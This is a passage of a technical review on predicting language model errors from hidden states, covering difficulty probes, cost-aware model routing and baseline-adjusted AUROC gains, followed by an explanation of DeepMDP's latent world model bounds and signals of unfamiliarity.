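| Words only, model's success rate | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

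Human difficulty was easier to predict than the models' success rates in every case, and much of it was apparent from the questions' wording alone. Noise in the labels explains part of the difference, because the GPT-OSS success rates came from only five samples per question. But the gap was still about 0.2 for the Qwen models, whose rates came from fifty samples per question.

As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, its accuracy on AMC rose from 60% to 84%, and its success rate became harder to predict. The text baseline's predictions also got worse, which suggests that the labels had become less informative. When a model answers most questions correctly in all five attempts, few questions differ in success rate.

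Lugoloobi and colleagues report a similar decline when a probe predicts whether a majority vote over five answers will be right. Averaged over three sets of mathematics questions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one. About four fifths of this fall came from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 questions, of which the model got just two wrong at the high setting. On the much larger MATH set, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Using a small neural network as the probe raised the high-setting average to 0.76, but this gain was also due to AIME. The results on 2,975 AMC questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, are better evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict.

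A probe trained on human difficulty does not track changes in what the model can do. Its correlation with human difficulty was nearly the same at all three settings, although the model solved many more of the questions at the high setting, so it would still mark these questions as hard. At every setting, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. GPT-OSS also wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so the length of its reasoning is a poor substitute for a probe.

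### Using difficulty to choose a model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to build a router, which chose among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS at each of its three settings. A separate probe for each option i estimated its chance of success, p_i. The router chose the option with the highest value of

p_i − λ · c_i

where c_i is the option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. For example, suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1 the scores are 0.79 and 0.85, so the router picks the expensive model. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.78 and 0.75, and it picks the cheap one.

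The table shows results on 5,000 MATH questions. Each chosen model answered five times, and the majority answer counted. Costs are based on commercial prices, and the router's costs include running the question through every candidate model to obtain that model's hidden states.

| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B for every question | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS, low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
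| GPT-OSS, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router with perfect knowledge of success | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The paper emphasizes that the router matched GPT-OSS at its high setting for about 70% less money. But using the medium setting for every question would save about as much and lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router with λ = 0.10 scored 0.7 points higher than that simpler policy and cost slightly more.

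The result with λ = 0 is more impressive, since it beat every individual option and cost a third less than the most expensive one. This is possible because the models fail on different questions. A router based on human difficulty could estimate how strong a model a question needs, but not which of two equally strong models is better at that question.

The benefit varied between datasets. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math 7B alone was right 94.5% of the time for $0.43, and the router cost $0.47 to match it. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best model's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74, but with only 30 questions this is weak evidence. It did so with λ set to 0.04, lower than on MATH. Anyone using such a router would have to choose λ without seeing the test results.

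### Difficulty and the correctness of a single answer

Even a perfect difficulty estimate gives every answer to a question the same score, so it cannot separate right from wrong answers to that question. The usual AUROC can still be high because it also compares answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers each of two questions ten times, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second, and each answer is scored by its question's success rate. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the score ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties because both answers belong to the same question. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90.

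Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC = f · AUROC_within + (1 − f) · AUROC_between

Here f is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. AUROC_within covers those pairs, and AUROC_between covers the rest. Any score based only on the question has an AUROC_within of exactly 0.5. Many studies collect only one answer per question, so f is zero and their results cannot show whether a probe detects anything about the answer itself.

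Bulut examined claims that hidden states reveal, within the first few tokens of reasoning, whether an attempt will succeed. On 192,000 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted whether a response would succeed with an AUROC of 0.873, without using anything from the response itself. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that reads the first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

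In a separate test on two small models, Bulut added early signals, including hidden-state features, to a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes zero, though a moderate benefit remains possible. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* likewise found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features such as the question's category, a difference within the noise.

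This doesn't rule out signals that appear later in a response. Researchers can test for those by comparing two answers to the same question. The limitation doesn't matter for a router that has to choose a model before any answer exists, because the success rate is all it can estimate at that point.

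## What hidden states add once the outputs are known

A probe can predict a model's errors from its hidden states with an AUROC of 0.85 and still be unnecessary, because the output probabilities, the text of the answer or the difficulty of the question may already point to the same errors. For someone who has those signals, the probe's usefulness depends on how much adding the hidden states improves error prediction.

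### Measuring the gain

A hidden-state probe with a lower AUROC can add more to a check on output probabilities than a probe with a higher one. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The check flags 60 of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so its AUROC is 0.80 (the other 40 wrong answers tie with the right ones). Probe A flags the same 60 wrong answers and five more, so its AUROC is 0.825. Probe B flags only 30 wrong answers, all of which the check missed, and its AUROC is 0.65. Neither probe flags any right answers. Combining the check with probe A gives an AUROC of 0.825, while combining it with probe B gives 0.95, because the check and probe B together flag 90 of the wrong answers.

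The added value of hidden states is therefore a difference between two classifiers tested on the same answers:

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

In the example, the gain is 0.025 for probe A and 0.15 for probe B.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of subtraction for studying what the layers of a language model represent. It describes a hypothetical representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Alone, this representation would predict parts of speech less well than a list of each word's usual one, but it would supply the information the list lacks. In ELMo, an older language model, the usual method of comparing separate scores put the first layer 0.20 bits ahead of the plain word vectors and the second layer 0.16 bits ahead. With the word vectors included in both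 probes, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the information that the second layer seemed to have lost was already in the word vectors.

### A strong baseline on two security tasks

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang used the measure to detect errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first task, the models read the name and description of a software weakness or attack technique and had to recall its identifier in a public catalogue. A response counted as wrong only if it included an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct. The second task was four-option multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The first task yielded about 8,700 responses per model and the second about 1,750.

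The baseline had five blocks of information:

- the answer itself (the identifier or the chosen letter)
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the response or of the chosen option
- generation signals, such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
- the prompt

The researchers combined the five blocks by stacking. They fitted a logistic regression to each block, then a second-level logistic regression to the five resulting scores. To measure the gain from hidden states, they added a sixth score, from a logistic regression on a hidden state about 70% of the way through the network. They trained the second level only on scores for answers that they hadn't used to train the first-level classifiers. Otherwise it would have given the most weight to whichever classifier had overfitted most. For the confidence intervals, they resampled whole prompts or questions,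 because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

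The hidden states predicted errors much better on the identifier task than on multiple choice. They added far less on identifiers, mainly because the baseline was already nearly perfect. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.9826. The same identifiers often appeared in both training and test responses, so the classifier may have memorized which ones exist. With a baseline of 0.9889, even a perfect detector could add only 0.0111. As a share of the remaining distance to 1, the gains were much more similar, at 14% for both models on identifiers, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

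A better probe made little difference to the gain. When the researchers turned each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue and read the hidden states for that statement, the probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain rose only to 0.0043. When they divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on one group at a time, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029. This version also changed the labels, so it isn't a clean test of memorization, but the result fits the explanation that the original task left little room for improvement.

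### How the choice of baseline changes the gain

Weakening the baseline can make hidden states look much more valuable. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from the baseline for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.568 and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The full detector's AUROC also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825.

Strengthening the baseline to include the full response, rather than only the text of the chosen option, cut Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. About a third of the original gain had therefore come from information in the text of the response, which usually explained the choice and had a median length of 886 characters. Qwen usually wrote a single letter, and its gain barely changed.

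A combined baseline can also be worse than its best part. For Qwen on multiple choice, the generation signals alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the 0.820 of all five blocks together. The hidden states therefore added about 0.023 over that single block, compared with 0.029 over all five. Replacing the logistic regression probe with a small neural network reduced the gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero, so a small gain may reflect a poor probe rather than a lack of information.

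### Adding difficulty to the baseline

None of these baselines directly measured question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined difficulty using Ouro-RLTT, the looped model described earlier. Given a few facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

The earlier AUROC of 0.758, from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, was 0.243 higher than that of token confidence (the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote). But the number of reasoning steps the question needs and the length of the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.686 without hidden states.

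Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions, all needing three or four steps, and fixed the analysis in advance.

| Baseline | Baseline alone | With hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

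About two thirds of the gain disappeared once the baseline included features of the question. One of these features was the correct option, which nobody would know in real use. Kirin included it because the hidden states contain some information about it, but it makes the baseline harder to beat than a practical one would be.

The method of combining the signals also changed between the first two rows. The older method compressed hidden states and baseline features together. Because there were 24,576 hidden coordinates and only a handful of baseline features, the baseline features received almost no weight, and the "combined" probe was in effect a probe on hidden states alone. The newer method compresses only the hidden states and then adds the baseline features.

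The gain of 0.053 is hard to interpret because it depends on how the software divides the questions for cross-validation. Over 31 random orderings, it ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. A test on 2,000 GSM8K problems gave a similar gain of 0.059, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.156. The held-out set contained only 85 wrong answers because the model is usually right on these problems.

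### Two answers to the same question

Difficulty can't explain the earlier result that Kirin's probe correctly ranked 74% of 73 pairs of answers, because both answers in each pair were to the same question. Token confidence and the question features together ranked only 52% of these pairs correctly.

Much of what the probe detected seems to relate to how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set of questions, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the correct one did. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The conclusions nearly always came after the 48 tokens the probe read, so something in the early reasoning seems to correlate with reaching a wrong conclusion quickly.

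DeBERTa, the fine-tuned language model that matched the probe by reading the same 48 tokens as text, ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly. Even a simple classifier based on words and character sequences ranked 75% correctly. Across questions, however, DeBERTa's result on the first set depended on how the answers were labelled. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

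The within-question result hasn't extended beyond this task and model. On GSM8K the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on another version of Ouro it ranked 57% of 102 logic pairs correctly. Both intervals include chance (50%), but neither rules out a modest signal.

### Results by loop and layer

Ouro-RLTT runs its 48 layers four times for each token, so researchers can read the same layer on each loop. To see when information about answer quality appears, Kirin trained probes to choose the best of several finished answers. A random choice would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. The third-loop result matched those of probes on the last layers at the end of the fourth loop, which succeeded 61% to 64% of the time. Layers 16 and 24 showed the same pattern, with most of the improvement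 on the second loop.

The first-loop signal may be even weaker than it looks. Control probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, which is above chance, and Kirin could not find out why. On the first loop, the layer 8 probe beat its own control by only 6 points.

Probes trained on the first loop lost 11 to 21 points when Kirin applied them to the fourth. But probes trained on the fourth loop did about as well on the first as probes trained there, except for a loss of about 5 points at layer 8. The simplest explanation is that every loop represents answer quality along mostly the same direction, but the signal on the first loop is too weak for a probe to find that direction accurately.

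Looping isn't necessary for such a signal. A probe on MiniCPM, an ordinary language model of similar size, chose the best answer 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Ouro-RLTT on the same data. Choosing the best answer also differs from predicting a model's own mistakes, since many of the wrong answers were made by deliberately corrupting correct ones. In a test on 16 questions, the ranking probes failed to identify which of the model's own answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.48.

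### From predicting errors to avoiding them

Adding hidden states to surface features helped in deciding which answers to accept. When Kirin kept the 70% of logic answers that ranked highest, 92.6% were right with both, against 88.4% with surface features alone. The probe read all the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and that reasoning often already contained the conclusion.

The probe was less successful at choosing among four finished answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, it picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector using only simple features, such as length and whether the answer had a final-answer line, picked a right one 35 times.

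Kirin also tried to make the model produce better answers, without success:

- Adding a direction to the hidden states during generation, with seven ways of choosing the direction, produced no consistent change in success.
- Copying the computation partway through and perturbing the copies found a right answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for ordinary sampling. This test had only four tasks.
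- Giving more loops to questions that a probe marked as hard did not clearly beat assigning the loops at random at any of 19 computing budgets.
- Training a small set of extra weights to respond to a chosen direction changed success by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

Kirin's best guess is that nothing in training connected these directions to whether the answer was right. The experiments were small, so larger ones might still find an effect.

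### When the outputs add little to the hidden states

Researchers can also test what the outputs add to a hidden-state probe. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained linear probes to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. They tested the probes on sentences from established grammar benchmarks, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

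On CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 (95% interval), compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the sentence's average log probability per token. Adding this log probability to the probe gave no consistent improvement across models and datasets. A regression on the hidden states explained 51% to 73% of the variation in log probability, so the hidden states already contained much of that information.

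Here hidden states add a lot to an output score, but the score is a single number that measures how likely a sentence is, not how grammatical it is. A rare but grammatical sentence therefore scores low. When Wang and colleagues tested plausibility instead, with pairs such as an actor winning an award or winning a battle, the log probability did better than the grammar probe. Adding the log probability to the hidden states may also have had some value that the test missed, since a penalty on large weights can limit the effect of one number among thousands of hidden coordinates.

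### Gains on new kinds of question

Hidden states can add more on new data than on data like the training set. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained error detectors for Qwen3.5 9B on questions that require combining several facts, then tested them on three sets of simpler factual questions. One version used hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns and measures of how much each layer changes the hidden state, while another used all of these except the hidden states themselves. The table shows both versions' AUROCs when the model answered from memory.

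| Test questions | Without hidden states | With hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.007 |
| PopQA | 0.900 | 0.924 | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.049 |
| Natural Questions | 0.754 | 0.814 | 0.060 |

The version without hidden states still used other measurements from inside the network, so the gain over outputs alone could be larger than the gap between the two versions. Neither version used repeated samples. On TriviaQA, the best method based on ten extra samples had an AUROC of 0.921, higher than either version, but it needed much more computation.

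Classifiers that used only the text also did worse on new data. They came within a few points of the full detector on the training datasets. But when the model answered using a retrieved passage, a fine-tuned text classifier fell to the low 0.60s on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while the full detector scored 0.896 and 0.930. Liu and colleagues think the text classifier learned links between the form of an answer and its correctness that held only in the training datasets.

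Orgad and colleagues found that probes lost most of their advantage over the logits on new tasks, except when the training and test tasks required similar skills. Liu and colleagues' test fits that exception because they used only factual questions. It doesn't show that hidden states would add as much when a probe trained on trivia is tested on mathematics.

### What a fair comparison needs

Large gains have mostly come from comparisons with one weak output score, while gains over strong baselines have ranged from a few thousandths to several hundredths. When the model makes few mistakes, as on GSM8K, even a test with thousands of answers can be too small to show whether there is a gain. A convincing comparison therefore needs enough wrong answers and a baseline that includes the answer's text and the question's difficulty. It should report the AUROC of the baseline, the hidden states and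 the two combined, because the gain alone can rise when the detector gets worse. If the claim is about individual answers, the test also needs pairs of answers to the same question.

Detectors should be tested on answers the model generates in normal use. Many benchmarks instead make the model read answers written in advance (teacher forcing), so a detector may recognize how the wrong answers were constructed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that this inflated AUROCs by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets. Once they controlled for it, most detectors did little better than guessing. Two supervised hidden-state probes still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the harder RAGTruth.

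The right baseline also depends on when the decision has to be made. Kirin used a baseline with the length and token probabilities of each finished answer, its agreement with the other samples, and the question features. Adding the probe on early reasoning to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept. But the baseline needs four complete answers, while the probe needs only the first 48 tokens of one answer on the logic task and the first 96 on GSM8K. A fair baseline for a decision that early would use only the question, the text so far and the token probabilities so far.

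## DeepMDP and what distance in a latent world model means

Distances between a classifier's hidden states have no guaranteed meaning, but some models of environments learn their hidden states under stricter conditions, which make it possible to prove what follows when two inputs have similar hidden states. Researchers at Google Brain and Johns Hopkins University published one such model, DeepMDP, in 2019. Its theorems concern how much reward an agent can expect, so they relate to confidence only indirectly.

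### Markov decision processes and world models

DeepMDP belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

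A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected total of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …], starting from state s

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

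A world model predicts how the environment will respond to actions, so an agent can compare actions without carrying them out. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) credit Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving the idea for neural networks in 2018 by training agents entirely inside a learned simulation. An Atari image has 33,600 values, but the positions and velocities of two paddles and a ball are enough to play Pong. A latent world model therefore makes its predictions in a smaller, learned representation instead of predicting every pixel.

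### DeepMDP's two losses

The model that Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DeepMDP* has three parts. An encoder φ turns each state s into a vector φ(s), the latent state, which is a hidden state like those in the earlier sections. A reward model R̄ predicts the reward from the latent state and the action, and a transition model P̄ predicts the next latent state. Training reduces two losses:

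reward loss: L_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

transition loss: L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

Here φP is the distribution of latent states that results from taking a real step in the environment and encoding the outcome. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the real next latent state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model predicts 1 with certainty. Half of the probability has to move a distance of 1, so W is 0.5. If the environment and the model are both deterministic, W is the distance between the predicted and actual next latent states.

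The theorems also need values to change smoothly across the latent space. Gelada and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the value V̄ calculated inside the model can change between latent states x and y:

|V̄(x) − V̄(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖

With K = 5, two latent states 0.1 apart differ in value by at most 0.5. For the best policy in the model, K follows from the smoothness of the other two parts:

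K = K_R / (1 − γ·K_P)

K_R limits how fast the predicted reward can change between latent states, and K_P limits how much one step can push two latent states apart. With γ = 0.9, K_R = 0.5 and K_P = 1, K is 5. Raising K_P to 1.05 raises K to about 9.1. Once K_P reaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11, the formula gives no limit, because small differences can grow at least as fast as the discount shrinks them. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that requiring K_P to stay below this value is a relatively strong assumption, though they don't need it when every episode ends after a limited time.

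### A bound on the error in values

If L_R and L_P are the largest losses for any state and action, the model's values cannot be far from the true ones:

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ·K·L_P) / (1 − γ)

To see why, let E be the largest error in value anywhere. In one step, the model's predicted reward can be off by up to L_R. Its predicted next latent state can be off by up to L_P, which changes the value by up to K·L_P, discounted by γ. The value error at the real next state is at most E, also discounted by γ. Therefore E ≤ L_R + γ·K·L_P + γ·E, and solving for E gives the bound.

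With γ = 0.9, K = 5 and both losses equal to 0.01, the bound is (0.01 + 0.045)/0.1 = 0.55. The transition loss contributes 0.45 of this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10, so an error of 0.55 is fairly small. The bound is much weaker for an agent that looks further ahead. Raising γ to 0.99 while keeping K_R and K_P the same raises K to 50 and the bound to 50.5, while values can reach at most 100.

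A second result compares two real states:

|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K·‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2·(L_R + γ·K·L_P)/(1 − γ)

In the example with γ = 0.9, two states 0.1 apart in the latent space differ in value by at most 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6. If both losses were zero, states with different values could not share a latent state. But two states can be far apart in the latent space and still have the same value, so a large latent distance is not evidence that their values differ, and still less that the model has made an error.

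### Bisimulation

Two states can have equal values by coincidence, for instance if one leads to a small reward now and the other to a larger one later. Bisimulation is a stricter equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if every action yields the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. In the Atari game Asteroids, the colours of the asteroids vary at random and don't affect play, so two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar.

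This definition treats two nearly identical states as no more alike than two unrelated ones. Bisimulation metrics replace it with a distance D:

D(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ)·|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ·W_D(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a))]

W_D is the Wasserstein distance, with D measuring how far probability moves. D appears on both sides of the equation because how much two states differ depends on how much the states that follow them differ. Exactly one D satisfies the equation, and it is zero only for bisimilar states.

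For example, suppose two states always lead to the same next state, but the first yields a reward of 1 and the second yields 0. With γ = 0.9, D is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The states' optimal values can differ by at most D/(1 − γ) = 1, which here equals the actual difference.

Gelada and colleagues proved that latent distance limits bisimulation distance:

D(s₁, s₂) ≤ (1 − γ)·K·‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2·(L_R + γ·K·L_P), with K = K_R/(1 − γ·K_P)

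With the earlier numbers, D is at most half the latent distance plus 0.11. If the losses are zero, states that map to the same latent state are bisimilar. So a short latent distance in a well-trained DeepMDP means two states will yield similar rewards whatever the agent does next.

That would be a useful property for a measure of unfamiliarity. Asteroids in a new colour should ideally lie close to familiar ones, because the change of colour has no consequences. But the theorem assumes that the losses are also small for the new state, and training can't ensure this for states it didn't include. The encoder could give an unfamiliar state the same latent representation as a familiar one that behaves quite differently, much as the hidden states of dogs fell among those of cats in an earlier section.

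Gelada and colleagues show that the bound on the model's values also holds for several ways of comparing distributions other than the Wasserstein distance, and that it covers the common practice of training a world model to give the real next state a high probability. The theorems about latent distance do not extend to those cases.

### Why the guarantee fades for rare states

Nobody can measure the largest loss over all states and actions in a complex environment. What training reduces is the average loss over the states in its data. Gelada and colleagues therefore also proved a local version, in which L_R and L_P are averages over the states a policy visits and d(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s:

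|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ K·‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + [(L_R + γ·K·L_P)/(1 − γ)]·(1/d(s₁) + 1/d(s₂))

The division by d(s) is necessary because the average error can be small even when the error in a rarely visited state is large. If the average error in value is 0.55 and one state accounts for 10% of the visits, the whole error could come from that state, where it would be 5.5. The table gives the last term of the bound for two equally common states, with γ = 0.9 and K = 5.

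| Share of time spent in each state | Average losses of 0.01 | Average losses of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 110 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 11 |

If values lie between 0 and 10, a bound above 10 is uninformative. With losses of 0.01, the bound is already uninformative for two states that each take up a tenth of the agent's time. With losses of 0.0001, it is informative for common states but not for rare ones. Most individual screens in a video game take up far less than a thousandth of the agent's time, so the theorem can't rule out large errors for them, though the model may still be accurate.

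The averages also have to come from the policy being evaluated. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends the bound on values to a policy other than the one that gathered the data, but only if the two are similar enough.

DeepMDP was built for representation learning, not for estimating confidence. Using the local theorem as a warning signal would require d(s), the frequency of each state, which the distance between two latent states does not provide. Getting it would mean estimating how densely the training data fill the latent space, and distance scores in classifiers have the same problem.

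### Experiments and the competition between the losses

Gelada and colleagues first tested DeepMDP on DonutWorld, a simulated circular track where an agent earns rewards for moving clockwise. The agent receives 32-by-32-pixel images, but its two position coordinates determine everything that happens. A DeepMDP with a two-dimensional latent space recovered these positions, so that nearby places on the track had nearby latent states. Latent distances in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, matched distances on the track less well, even when its reconstructions were nearly perfect.

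In a second version, the agent started on one of four identical tracks and could not leave it. The DeepMDP gave corresponding places on different tracks almost the same latent state, as bisimulation requires. This clearly demonstrates the idea in a very simple environment, but the evidence is heat maps, with no measure of how well distance predicts errors.

Training was harder than the theory suggests because lowering the transition loss can raise the reward loss. The easiest way to predict the next latent state is to encode every state as zero. The transition loss is then zero, but the latent state contains no information and the reward loss is high. In DonutWorld, training collapsed to this solution early and recovered after a few thousand steps.

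On Atari games, the latent states collapsed to zero when the encoder was trained on these two losses alone. Larger training batches did not solve this. Adding a third loss for reconstructing the game's image raised the agent's scores only to the level of an agent with a random, untrained encoder.

DeepMDP did much better as an addition to C51, an agent that learns values without a world model. Gelada and colleagues trained C51 with and without the DeepMDP losses, three times each on 60 games. With the losses, the best average score was higher in 44 games, lower in 14 and equal in two. It roughly doubled in Zaxxon, from 7,437 to 14,723, and fell by about half in Elevator Action, from 73,943 to 37,854. Predicting the next latent state also helped C51 more than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next one, probably because the images contain many details that don't matter for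 play.

On the games where DeepMDP tested each loss separately, the transition loss alone did as well as both together, and the reward loss alone made performance fall sharply in Seaquest. C51's training already depends on rewards, which may be why the reward loss was unnecessary and the latent states did not collapse without it.

### Later latent world models

The meaning of latent distance depends on what training requires of the latent space, which varies among later models. According to *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026), Deep Bisimulation for Control (2021) trains the encoder to make latent distances match bisimulation distances. DeepMDP's theorem gives only an upper limit on bisimulation distance, but if Deep Bisimulation for Control succeeds, a large latent distance also indicates a difference in behaviour.

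Other model designs trade this link for better planning or broader training data. Dreamer learns latent states from which it can reconstruct images and predict rewards, then trains its policy entirely on imagined sequences of those states. According to *On Training in Imagination* (2026), the original TD-MPC plans a short way ahead in its latent space and estimates later rewards with a learned value function. Its successor, TD-MPC2, also learns its latent space together with its planning objective.

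Joint-embedding predictive models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 and the smaller LeWorldModel, learn by predicting the representation of one part of a video from the rest, or of the next moment from the current one. They don't reconstruct pixels and usually don't use rewards. LeWorldModel has a penalty that keeps its latent states spread out in a roughly Gaussian distribution, to prevent the kind of collapse seen in DeepMDP.

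If a model is trained without a reward loss, DeepMDP's theorems don't apply to it, and two of its latent states can be close even though one is much more valuable. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a reward-free bisimulation distance to such a model. It proves that states close together in the new space have similar planning costs, but the bound on the difference grows with the number of steps planned.

### Three signals of unfamiliarity

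All of these models offer ways to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. The simplest is prediction error. After the agent acts, it encodes the new observation and compares the result with the latent state it predicted, ẑ:

error = ‖φ(s_(t+1)) − ẑ_(t+1)‖

The signal needs almost no extra computation. It arrives only after the action that caused the surprise, but in time to affect the next one. It is also high when the environment is random, even in situations the agent has seen many times, and low when the encoder has discarded whatever changed.

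Disagreement is available before the agent acts. Researchers train several predictors g_1 to g_M on the same data from different random starting weights. The predictors tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. One way to measure this is the variance of their predictions for latent state z and action a, where ḡ is their average:

U(z, a) = (1/M)·Σ ‖g_i(z, a) − ḡ(z, a)‖²

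If five predictors of a single coordinate give 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, U is 0.004. If they give 0, 2, 1, −1 and 3, the average is still 1 but U is 2. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) avoids training several predictors by sampling several futures from one model and measuring how much they vary. These samples also vary when the environment is random, so high variance does not necessarily mean the model lacks data.

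Latent distance measures how far a latent state lies from those in the training data. One can calculate it for the current state before the agent acts, or for a predicted state. *MEND* (2026) uses a density score of this kind to flag implausible predictions without examples labelled as errors, and then correct them.

### Testing disagreement and distance

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared the outcomes that world models predicted with what happened when a simulator carried out the same actions. One test used five versions of PreJEPA, a model that makes predictions from the features of a pre-trained image network. The rank correlation between disagreement among the versions and actual error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. It was only 0.027 when the actions were random, which took the model further from its training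 data, where a warning would be most useful.

Adding latent distance seems an obvious remedy, and an equal-weight average of the two signals slightly improved the overall ranking on PreJEPA. Vakalis then applied the same average to two other models without adjusting it. The table gives rank correlations with the actual errors.

| Model | Disagreement | Latent distance | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
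| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

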